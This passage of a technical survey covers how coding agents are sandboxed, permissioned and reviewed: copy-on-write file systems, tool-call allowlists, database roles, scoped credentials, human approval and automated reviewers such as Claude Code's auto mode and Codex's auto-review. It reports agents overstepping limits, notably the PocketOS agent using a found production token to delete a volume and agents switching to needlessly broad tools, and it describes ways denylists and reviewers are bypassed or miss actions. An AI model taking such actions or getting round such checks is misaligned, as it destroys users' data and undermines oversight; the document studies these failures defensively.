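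The strict sandbox would do even worse if users mainly turned it off for work on live systems, where a mistake costs most.

### Disposable copies and staging environments

A workspace sandbox cannot protect uncommitted work that the agent is supposed to edit, but giving the agent a copy does. Anna could copy the project into a container without attaching the original folder, let the agent work there, and bring back only the changes she wants. If the agent deleted `src`, she could discard the container and still have the original folder.

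The copy has to be completely separate from the original. Anthropic warns that if a container has the original folder attached with write access, commands run in the container can change the original files. A Git worktree, which is a second working folder for the same project, shares its history with the original folder. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands in a worktree write to most of that history, so a command could damage commits that the original folder relies on.

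A file system can also make changes provisional without a full copy. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that does this. When an agent opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the edits there. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on disk. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and decides whether to apply them. The agent cannot apply them itself. Because YoloFS covers the whole disk, it would also keep the deletion of a home directory from taking effect until the user approved it.

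In a test of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to the agent to serve the task, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it. YoloFS's developers ran both tests themselves. YoloFS cannot reverse a request that has already reached a cloud provider.

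With snapshots, the agent instead changes the real files, and the harness keeps earlier versions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that saves the project in a separate git repository at every step that modifies files, so the user can restore work they never committed. OpenDev keeps this repository in the user's home directory, so an unrestricted `rm -rf "$HOME"` would delete the snapshots along with the project. A sandbox that limited writes to the project folder would protect the snapshots.

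A staging environment is a larger copy, with its own running service and database. It protects production only if nothing in staging can reach production. If the shop's staging and live databases were on one server and the same account could change both, one wrong database name in a `DROP` command would destroy live data. Even with separate databases, a cleanup in staging would remove the product photographs that customers see if both versions of the shop stored them in the same cloud folder.

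At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging but found a token that could delete the production volume. The provider's host was in $N$ and the token was in $K$, so working in staging did not protect production. To avoid this, staging needs its own storage and accounts, and the agent's machine must not hold any credentials that work in production. Anna can check part of this by trying to read a harmless production record from staging with each available credential. Every attempt should fail.

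### How well researchers have tested sandboxes

There is little evidence that sandboxes prevent accidents in everyday use. Rashidi's July 2026 survey collected 39 papers on the security of the systems that run agents' commands. Only five proposed or evaluated ways to isolate an agent, and one of those was mainly about letting a person take over from the agent. Another of the five reported that its sandbox intercepted every high-risk command and rolled back every change it needed to, but only in the paper's own tests.

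None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark, so it is unclear whether a developer would gain more from a tighter sandbox or from finer permissions, or how much using both would help. Rashidi worked alone and did not search exhaustively, so he may have missed relevant comparisons.

He also found that none of the access-control papers addressed overeager actions, and he suggests replaying recorded cases to see how many an access-control system would stop. Researchers could test sandboxes the same way. In the five-file cleanup that Qu and colleagues tested, every file was in the folder the agent had to tidy, so a sandbox that let the agent write there would also have let it delete the only copy of the production passwords.

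## Allowlists and limited credentials

A sandbox that lets an agent write to a folder also lets it delete the files there. A policy on tool calls can be more selective, allowing one operation on a table and refusing another. With limited credentials, the database or cloud provider itself refuses anything the agent's account has no right to do.

### How a policy decides on a call

A policy is a list of rules that software applies to each complete tool call before running it. A rule can depend on the tool's name, its arguments and the target, such as a table or a server. The software then allows the call, refuses it, or asks a person.

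Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define this precisely for a system of the same name. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. When a call arrives, Progent does the following:

1. It picks out the rules for that tool.
2. It checks the forbid rules, and refuses the call if one matches.
3. It checks the allow rules, and runs the call unchanged if one matches.
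4. It refuses the call if nothing has matched.

So a call $c$ runs only under this condition:

$$\text{no forbid rule matches } c \;\wedge\; \text{at least one allow rule matches } c$$

When Progent refuses a tool call, it can end the session, ask the user, or send the model an error message. Asking works only if someone is available to answer. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Claude Code refuses calls from background sub-agents that would otherwise require asking the user.

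The last step makes Progent's policy an allowlist. A denylist blocks the operations on it and allows everything else. Yang's checker, AgentTrust, is closer to a denylist. By default it allows any call that matches none of its 170 rules and 42 risk patterns, though an operator can set it to send such calls for review.

Allowlists and denylists differ most on operations that the list's writer didn't anticipate. An allowlist blocks these, which wastes some time when the command is harmless, while a denylist runs them even when they are destructive. Rashidi describes a study called ShellSieve, which collected 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed. An agent can also bypass a denylist by accident, since a list that forbids `rm -rf` does not stop `find . -delete` or Python's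 `shutil.rmtree`, which are ordinary ways to delete files.

### Why command names are too coarse

A rule that allows `git` by name allows both `git status`, which reports which files have changed, and `git reset --hard`, which discards the changes. Similarly, a rule that allows `rm` allows both `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which removes packages that a project can reinstall, and `rm -rf /`, which targets the whole disk. A list of tool names would be useless for the shop because every query goes through `run_sql`.

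One shell call can also contain several operations:

`cd build && ls; rm -rf *`

A harness that checks only the first word of `cd build; rm -rf *` would allow the command, because `cd` is harmless. If the folder `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails, but the shell still runs `rm -rf *` and deletes the contents of the current folder.

The coding system in *Sema Code* (2026) has a language model split such a string into separate commands, then compares the start of each with a list of permitted ones. This would catch the `rm` above, but it may miss `find . -delete` if the list permits `find` for searching. The model could also split a complicated string wrongly.

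Variables cause a further problem because the text a rule checks may not contain the real target. AgentTrust decodes some kinds of quoting and replaces variables with values assigned in the same text. When Yang switched this step off, the share of dangerous commands that the checker missed on a set of 630 rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Many of those commands were deliberately disguised. The step helps less with accidents like the `$HOME` deletions, where the text may not contain the variable's real value.

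### A policy for `run_sql`

A small policy for the shop might contain these rules, which the harness applies from top to bottom:

| If the query... | Decision |
|---|---|
| contains a `DROP` or `TRUNCATE` statement | Refuse |
| only reads data | Allow |
| is a single `UPDATE` on `orders` or `customers` that changes at most 50 rows | Allow |
| is a single `DELETE` | Ask |
| does anything else | Refuse |

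The employee's count of old orders would run immediately, and marking one order as paid would need no approval. The `DELETE` that followed "tidy those up" would go to a person for approval. An `UPDATE` missing its `WHERE` condition would exceed the limit because it would change every order.

The harness has to parse the SQL to apply these rules. Searching for the word "drop" would block a harmless query for delivery notes that mention a "drop-off". Checking only that the query starts with `SELECT` would allow `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE orders` if the connection accepts several statements at once. In PostgreSQL, even a single `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows.

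The row limit needs a different method, because the text of an `UPDATE` does not show how many rows it will change. The harness can run the statement in a transaction, read the row count, and commit only if the count is 50 or less.

An agent could still change 50,000 orders with 1,000 permitted updates, so the harness should also keep a total of the orders changed in a session. *ToolGuardian* (2026) is a policy system that looks for such combinations of calls, which are plausible individually but unsafe together. AgentTrust has seven patterns for dangerous sequences, including one for data destruction. Switching them off did not change its accuracy, but Yang's benchmarks test commands one at a time, so they could not show a benefit.

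### The same limits inside the database

A database role is an account with its own rights. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create one for the agent like this:

```
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, customers TO shop_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status, note) ON orders TO shop_agent;
```

The role can read two tables and change two columns of one of them. The grants don't need to mention `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`, because PostgreSQL normally gives a new role no rights over existing tables, and a role that doesn't own a table ordinarily cannot drop it. The grants therefore act as an allowlist. They can also be narrower than the harness's rules, since this role can correct an order's status but not its price.

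Grants can't limit how many rows an update changes. The administrator can add a limit with a trigger, which is code that the database runs when data changes. The trigger counts the changed rows and, if there are more than 50, raises an error that cancels the update.

Suppose the harness has a faulty parser that classes this query as a read:

```
WITH old AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM old;
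```

The harness sends the query, but PostgreSQL checks whether `shop_agent` may delete from `orders` before it removes anything. The role lacks that right, so the whole query fails. It would also fail if the agent bypassed `run_sql` and connected from a Python script with the same account. The harness has to predict a query's effect from its text, while the database checks the operation it is about to perform.

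This protection has gaps. An administrator can create functions that run with their owner's rights, and if the agent can call one that deletes orders, it can delete them without having the `DELETE` right itself. The agent can also do damage with the rights its role does have, for example by marking 50 valid orders as cancelled. And a role can't send a doubtful deletion to a person for review. The shop would do best to use the role to block operations that the agent should never perform, and the harness's policy to handle those that depend on the request.

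### Limiting what a credential can do

Agents sometimes use more access than they need, even when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three with narrow privileges and three with broader ones, such as administrator access. The narrow tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection.

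Six of the eleven models used a broad tool without first trying every narrow one in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Switching after two failures can be reasonable, but the pattern resembles the PocketOS case, where a credential problem led the agent to a more powerful token.

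Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less once the tools began to fail. Training against harmful requests did not reliably help either. It made Qwen2.5-7B much less likely to assist with harmful tasks, but the model's use of needlessly broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically against this habit lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios. It is safer to withhold needlessly broad tools and tokens, since the agent then can't use them.

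For credentials, this means separate tokens for staging and production, short lifetimes, and no right to delete unless the task needs it. Secrets should also stay out of files that the agent can read. The PocketOS token, which Techzine describes as intended for a limited function, broke most of these rules. Each restriction would have had a different effect:

| Restriction on the token | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
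|---|---|
| Only changes to web domains | Yes, because deleting a volume would have been outside its rights |
| Only one environment | Yes for a staging token, but not for a production one |
| A short lifetime | Only if the token had expired before the agent found it |
| Storage out of the agent's reach | Yes, unless the agent had found another credential |

The second row matters because a token for managing web domains may need to work on the live site. A production token with full rights would still have allowed the deletion of the production volume, so limiting the operations the token allowed would have been the better fix.

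If a provider doesn't offer such limits, a company can keep the token in its own small service that accepts only requests to change domains. The agent calls that service and never receives the token.

A credential can expire when a task ends instead of at a set time. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which issues a time-limited token for each part of a job and revokes it when that part ends. The agent might receive permission to empty `orders_test` and lose that permission before starting on the monthly report.

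### How well AgentTrust's rules work

Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 commands and then on a further 630. The table shows the results for the two sets in that order. A missed command is a dangerous one that the checker let run, with or without a warning. A flagged command is a safe one that the checker warned about, held or blocked.

| Checker | Dangerous commands missed | Safe commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
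| Denylist of 50 patterns | 88.4% / 85.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% / 6.4% | 2.3% / 2.1% |
| The language model DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3% / 1.7% | 7.5% / 3.2% |
| AgentTrust's rules with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% / 0.3% | 9.0% / 4.8% |

AgentTrust's rules took about two milliseconds per command, while DeepSeek-V3 took more than a second. Adding the model to the rules nearly eliminated missed dangers but caused more false alarms.

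False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in the table, because over half of the 630 commands were dangerous. If an agent made 100,000 calls and one in 1,000 were dangerous, a checker with the rates for the rules alone on the larger set would stop about 94 of the 100 dangerous calls. It would also flag about 2,100 safe ones, or about 22 false alarms for every dangerous call stopped.

The tests cover accidental damage as well as attacks, so they are more relevant to ordinary work than most such tests. However, Yang wrote both the rules and the labels, and added rules after seeing which of the 630 commands the checker missed. The paper also gives two figures for overall accuracy on that set, 95.4% and 96.7%.

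The labels reflect whether the command is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves credentials, but not what the user has permitted. A checker could score perfectly and still block a deletion the user asked for, or allow a small edit the user ruled out. Yang did not measure whether agents completed their tasks with AgentTrust switched on.

### Policies written for each task

A fixed policy has to suit every task, so it is usually too broad for any particular one. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent works. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has found the right Slack account,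 a further revision limits messages to that account.

Before accepting a revision, Progent uses a solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy $P$ with the new one $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A revision that would allow anything new needs approval. Only 6% of revisions did in Shi and colleagues' tests.

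On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% when every policy expansion was approved automatically. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged, and zero when a careful person reviewed each policy. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

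These results concern attacks and may not carry over to honest mistakes. The policy works against an attack because the request is trustworthy and the harmful instruction comes from elsewhere. When the shop's employee writes "tidy those up", the request itself is ambiguous. If the model that writes the policy takes it as permission to delete, the policy will allow the `DELETE`. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks can lead to overly broad policies.

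They also used the same model, GPT-4o, as the agent and the policy writer in their main tests. Suppose the agent and the policy writer each misread a cleanup request 10% of the time. Both would misread it 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they always made the same errors, in which case the policy would prevent none of the resulting deletions.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives some evidence on how a request's wording affects PAUTH, a system that turns each request into exact rules and blocks any call they don't allow. On 100 tasks with fully specified descriptions, PAUTH allowed all the legitimate work without asking the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Some of these calls had the wrong payment amount or recipient, mistakes an agent could also make by accident. With vaguer descriptions, PAUTH still blocked all 634. If it fails to generate a needed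 rule, it asks the user.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding. Given only the request and the list of project files, a model predicts which files and commands the task will need, and the system then gives each agent access only to those its step requires. The evaluation again used injected instructions. *SkillScope* (2026) checks saved skills for actions that go beyond the user's task and adds constraints that block them.

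*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) addresses a problem closer to honest errors. It defines the authority sufficient for each task and penalizes a model during training for using more, even if the final result is correct. This trains the model to be careful but does not block a call that it gets wrong.

### Who writes the rules

All the enforcement systems Rashidi surveyed assume an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and people can easily make mistakes when writing them.

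Mistakes can occur even when a company has written down its policies. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that translates written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 46.5% and 44.1% to zero for the two models reported here. On the travel tasks, one rule was weaker than the clause it came from, and an attacker's calendar entry got through. In nine office tests, the agent also carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered, but the benchmark's score did not count them, so a low attack rate does not rule out data loss.

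A company could instead derive rules from past work. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts a policy from trusted, harmless tasks, and evidence of attacks can only make the policy stricter. For deletions, this approach has the same weakness as learning from demonstrations, since successful `DELETE` calls on test tables could lead to a rule that allows `DELETE` in general.

Progent sensibly separates fixed policies from policies for particular tasks. An organization writes the fixed policies, which apply to every task, and a task's own policy cannot override what they forbid. The shop's database administrator could permanently forbid `DROP`, while a model decides which tables today's request needs. A mistake by the model could then cause a bad update to some orders, but it could not drop the whole table.

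### What refusing too much costs

Restrictions also block useful work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks with and without limits. The strictest setting allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. These limits apply to the operating system rather than to tool calls, and the study did not measure how much harm they prevented.

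Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible, but average success also fell on the other 82, from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents seldom gave up when the limits blocked them. Of the additional failures on those 82 tasks, about 59% were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. In a closer study of two tasks, 97% of the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not download it. That kind of workaround is only slow, but the agent at PocketOS used a token with more permissions. A company that tightens an agent's permissions therefore also needs to remove other credentials the agent can reach.

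The wording of a refusal may also affect what the agent does next. Progent's default message is a request to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. That is reasonable after an attack, since the user's real task still needs doing, but after an honest mistake it could encourage the agent to make the same deletion another way. A message such as "You may not delete orders. Tell the user what you wanted to remove" might be safer, though this needs testing.

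Hiding unauthorized tools from a model has mixed effects. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a proxy that shows a model only the tools it is authorized to use. The proxy never blocked an authorized call. Success on ordinary requests rose from 73.6% to 82.1% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 59.3% to 48.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a request needed a hidden tool, Llama still called another tool 71% of the time. Permitted tools therefore need limits on their arguments, even if the agent has no dangerous tools.

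A company can estimate how much a policy will hinder its agents before using it. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's reference solution under the strictest limits. The agents' success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks where that solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where it failed and another solution was possible. The shop could likewise run last month's legitimate queries through the `shop_agent` role on a copy of the database. If a necessary query fails, the administrator can grant only the right it needs and keep the other restrictions.

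## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

Under the shop's policy for `run_sql`, a person must approve any single `DELETE`. This helps only if the person can tell from the request what the call will do, and still reads requests carefully after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model as the reviewer instead. This avoids reviewer fatigue, but the model can misjudge what the user has allowed.

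### What a useful request shows

Suppose the harness shows the employee this line above two buttons, "Allow" and "Deny":

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2024-10-01'`

An employee who doesn't know SQL learns almost nothing from it. Even a programmer can't tell which database the query will reach or how many rows it will delete. The harness could look up both before asking, and show something like this:

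| Item | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Target | The `orders` table in the live database |
| Effect | Deletes 48,210 orders, including 312 disputed ones |
| Reversibility | Permanent; the latest backup is from 2 a.m. today |
| Your request | "Good, tidy those up." |

The harness should collect these facts itself, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy would repeat the mistake in any summary it wrote for the request. For a shell command, the harness should show the real path, such as `/Users/anna`, instead of `$HOME`.

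Many approval prompts show only the command. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31 involved prompts that did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action.

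In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and 12 actions to approve or deny. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to that auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

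| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information came with fewer bad approvals, but people took about twice as long to decide, and even with the best interface they approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating it lowered bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. The study was exploratory, its volunteers were unpaid, and its scenarios involved attacks instead of honest mistakes.

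### Why people stop reading requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it put the figure at 97%.

Careful reviewers could also produce these approval rates. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. According to the August announcement, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

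Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent do nearly anything. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of their 290 reports. Some users in those 80 reports had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

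*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A harness that learned from past approvals what to allow could therefore keep allowing actions that someone approved only because they were tired. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, suggests that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary may also read its approval requests less closely. They may be counting on their ability to step in, but a deletion can finish in nine seconds, which leaves little time to stop it.

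### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's August announcement describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

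The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because they should have refused every planted command.

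The breakdown also shows roughly how much a person adds to an automated reviewer. Testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. They did worse on the allowed commands, where a backup would have been most useful, perhaps because some commands were harder for both testers and auto mode to recognize as dangerous.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a change of default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. A developer whose company depends on that database might read approval prompts more carefully, although people doing familiar work can also approve them out of habit. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is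 still strong evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, because testers missed most of the commands they should have blocked, even early in a session.

The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. At the level of harm that includes deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

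### How auto mode reviews a call

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode reviews only some actions. Read-only tools, actions that match a user's narrow permission rules, and edits to files inside the project run without further checks. Anthropic exempts these edits because the user can review them through version control. The remaining calls, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Auto mode ignores permission rules broad enough to let any program run, since they would exempt the most dangerous calls from review.

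The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. In the shop, it would receive the question about old orders, the `SELECT` query, the reply "Good, tidy those up" and the proposed `DELETE`. It would not receive the count of 48,210 or any claim by the agent that the rows were disposable. Under its instructions, an action the agent chose is unauthorized unless the user has approved it. The instructions include "clean up my branches" as an example of a request that does not authorize a mass deletion, so the classifier should block this `DELETE`.

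Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken argument cannot sway the reviewer. It leaves out tool results mainly as a defence against prompt injection. In its tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But the classifier may then lack facts it needs. If the agent picks the name of a job to cancel, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the name came from a query or the agent invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of this context. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, the classifier now receives the repository's status, which shows whether there is uncommitted work to lose.

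The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most calls pass the filter and skip this slower check.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no one is available to approve calls, it ends the process. Only blocked calls trigger this fallback, so it does not bring in a person when the classifier wrongly allows a call.

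A sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as its user's request, so a task the user never requested can look fully authorized. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task when the main agent assigns it. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again at the end, but by then it can only warn about a deletion that has already happened.

Auto mode began as an optional preview. By version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it was the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The errors of one classifier therefore now affect many people who never chose auto mode.

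### The March error rates

Anthropic estimated false alarms from 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It estimated misses from 52 real overeager actions, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

| Review | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

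The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had flagged. Without it, auto mode would block about one in 12 safe calls.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%, even if the cases are typical.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user might have said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without mentioning a forced push, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Agents make a similar mistake with remembered waivers of approval.

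In the August study, auto mode missed 11%, compared with 17% in March. The difference may be chance, given the small March sample, but Anthropic had also changed the classifier between the studies, and the tests measured different things. A clearly dangerous command planted in a coding session probably has little connection to what the user wants, so the classifier mainly has to detect the danger. A real overeager action comes from the user's request, so the classifier has to determine how far that request extends. The March figure is therefore more relevant to accidents during ordinary work, despite the smaller sample.

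### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

Suppose that 10 of an agent's next 10,000 calls are dangerous. This is an assumption, because nobody has published the real proportion. At the March rates, auto mode would produce these numbers:

$$9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ false alarms}$$
$$10 \times 0.83 = 8.3 \text{ catches} \qquad 10 \times 0.17 = 1.7 \text{ misses}$$

| Reviewer | False alarms | Dangerous calls caught | Dangerous calls missed |
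|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| A person at the August rate | Unknown | 1.4 | 8.6 |

Auto mode wrongly blocks just 0.4% of safe calls, but dangerous calls are so rare that only about one in six of its refusals would be correct. AgentTrust's rules also produce more false alarms than catches for this reason. This is tolerable when a false alarm makes the agent retry once. If each refusal interrupted a person instead, that person would soon learn that most refusals were wrong.

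The last two rows come from different tests, and the person's rate comes from testers who faced obvious dangers. Using the August rates for both would give 1.1 misses for auto mode and 8.6 for the person. An attentive reviewer could do much better than the testers, but would have to catch more than 83% of real overeager actions to beat auto mode's March rate. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

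At these rates, auto mode would miss 17 dangerous calls in 100,000. Even with so few misses, one could delete a company's only database, so auto mode still needs a sandbox, limited credentials and backups.

### Codex's automatic review

In Codex, commands that the sandbox permits run without review. When the agent asks to do something outside those limits, such as reach a new website or change a file outside the workspace, an automated reviewer, which is a separate Codex agent, decides whether to allow it.

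Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of those 720. The reviewer refused seven, after which the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look up missing facts through read-only actions, though it rarely does. In the shop example, an earlier result might therefore show the reviewer that the database is live, but a mistaken statement by the agent might also lead it to treat the database as a test copy. No published test compares the two designs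 on the same mistakes.

OpenAI reports that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included irreversible operations. It approved 99.1% of the user-approved requests it received in a sample of real internal traffic. The second figure measures convenience more than accuracy, because tired users may have approved some requests that the reviewer was right to refuse.

After a refusal, OpenAI tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents look for alternatives after a denial, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action and not just the method. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

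The reviewer works only at the sandbox boundary, so it would not examine `rm -rf src` in Anna's workspace, where the sandbox allows deletion. It also does not run in full-access mode.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Outside researchers have tested auto mode on requests that make authorization hard to judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 such requests to cancel computing jobs, delete code branches, restart services and clear stored files. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorizes the agent to cancel that user's job, but not similarly named jobs that belong to someone else. Fixed rules determine which targets are in scope.

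Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. By the benchmark's rules, 142 of them were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits it did not review | 100% | 0% |

More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. In this benchmark, such a file could represent a whole storage system, so removing a line from it counted as deleting stored data. In many real projects, editing a local list would not delete anything in the cloud. But some teams keep project files that control live systems, and auto mode would not review edits to those files either.

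The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that it did review, so the gap in coverage doesn't explain most of the result. The classifier also seemed to react more to the size of an operation than to who owned the target. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when the request used the broadest wording, though the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. For production systems, the classifier missed fewer unsafe actions than for low-risk systems (74.7% against 88.1%) but blocked many more safe actions (34.8% against 9.2%).

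Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%, or four more tasks out of 128, compared with running the same model without permission checks. The share rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for restarting services, fell from 21.9% to 18.8% for clearing stored files, and did not change for the other two kinds of task.

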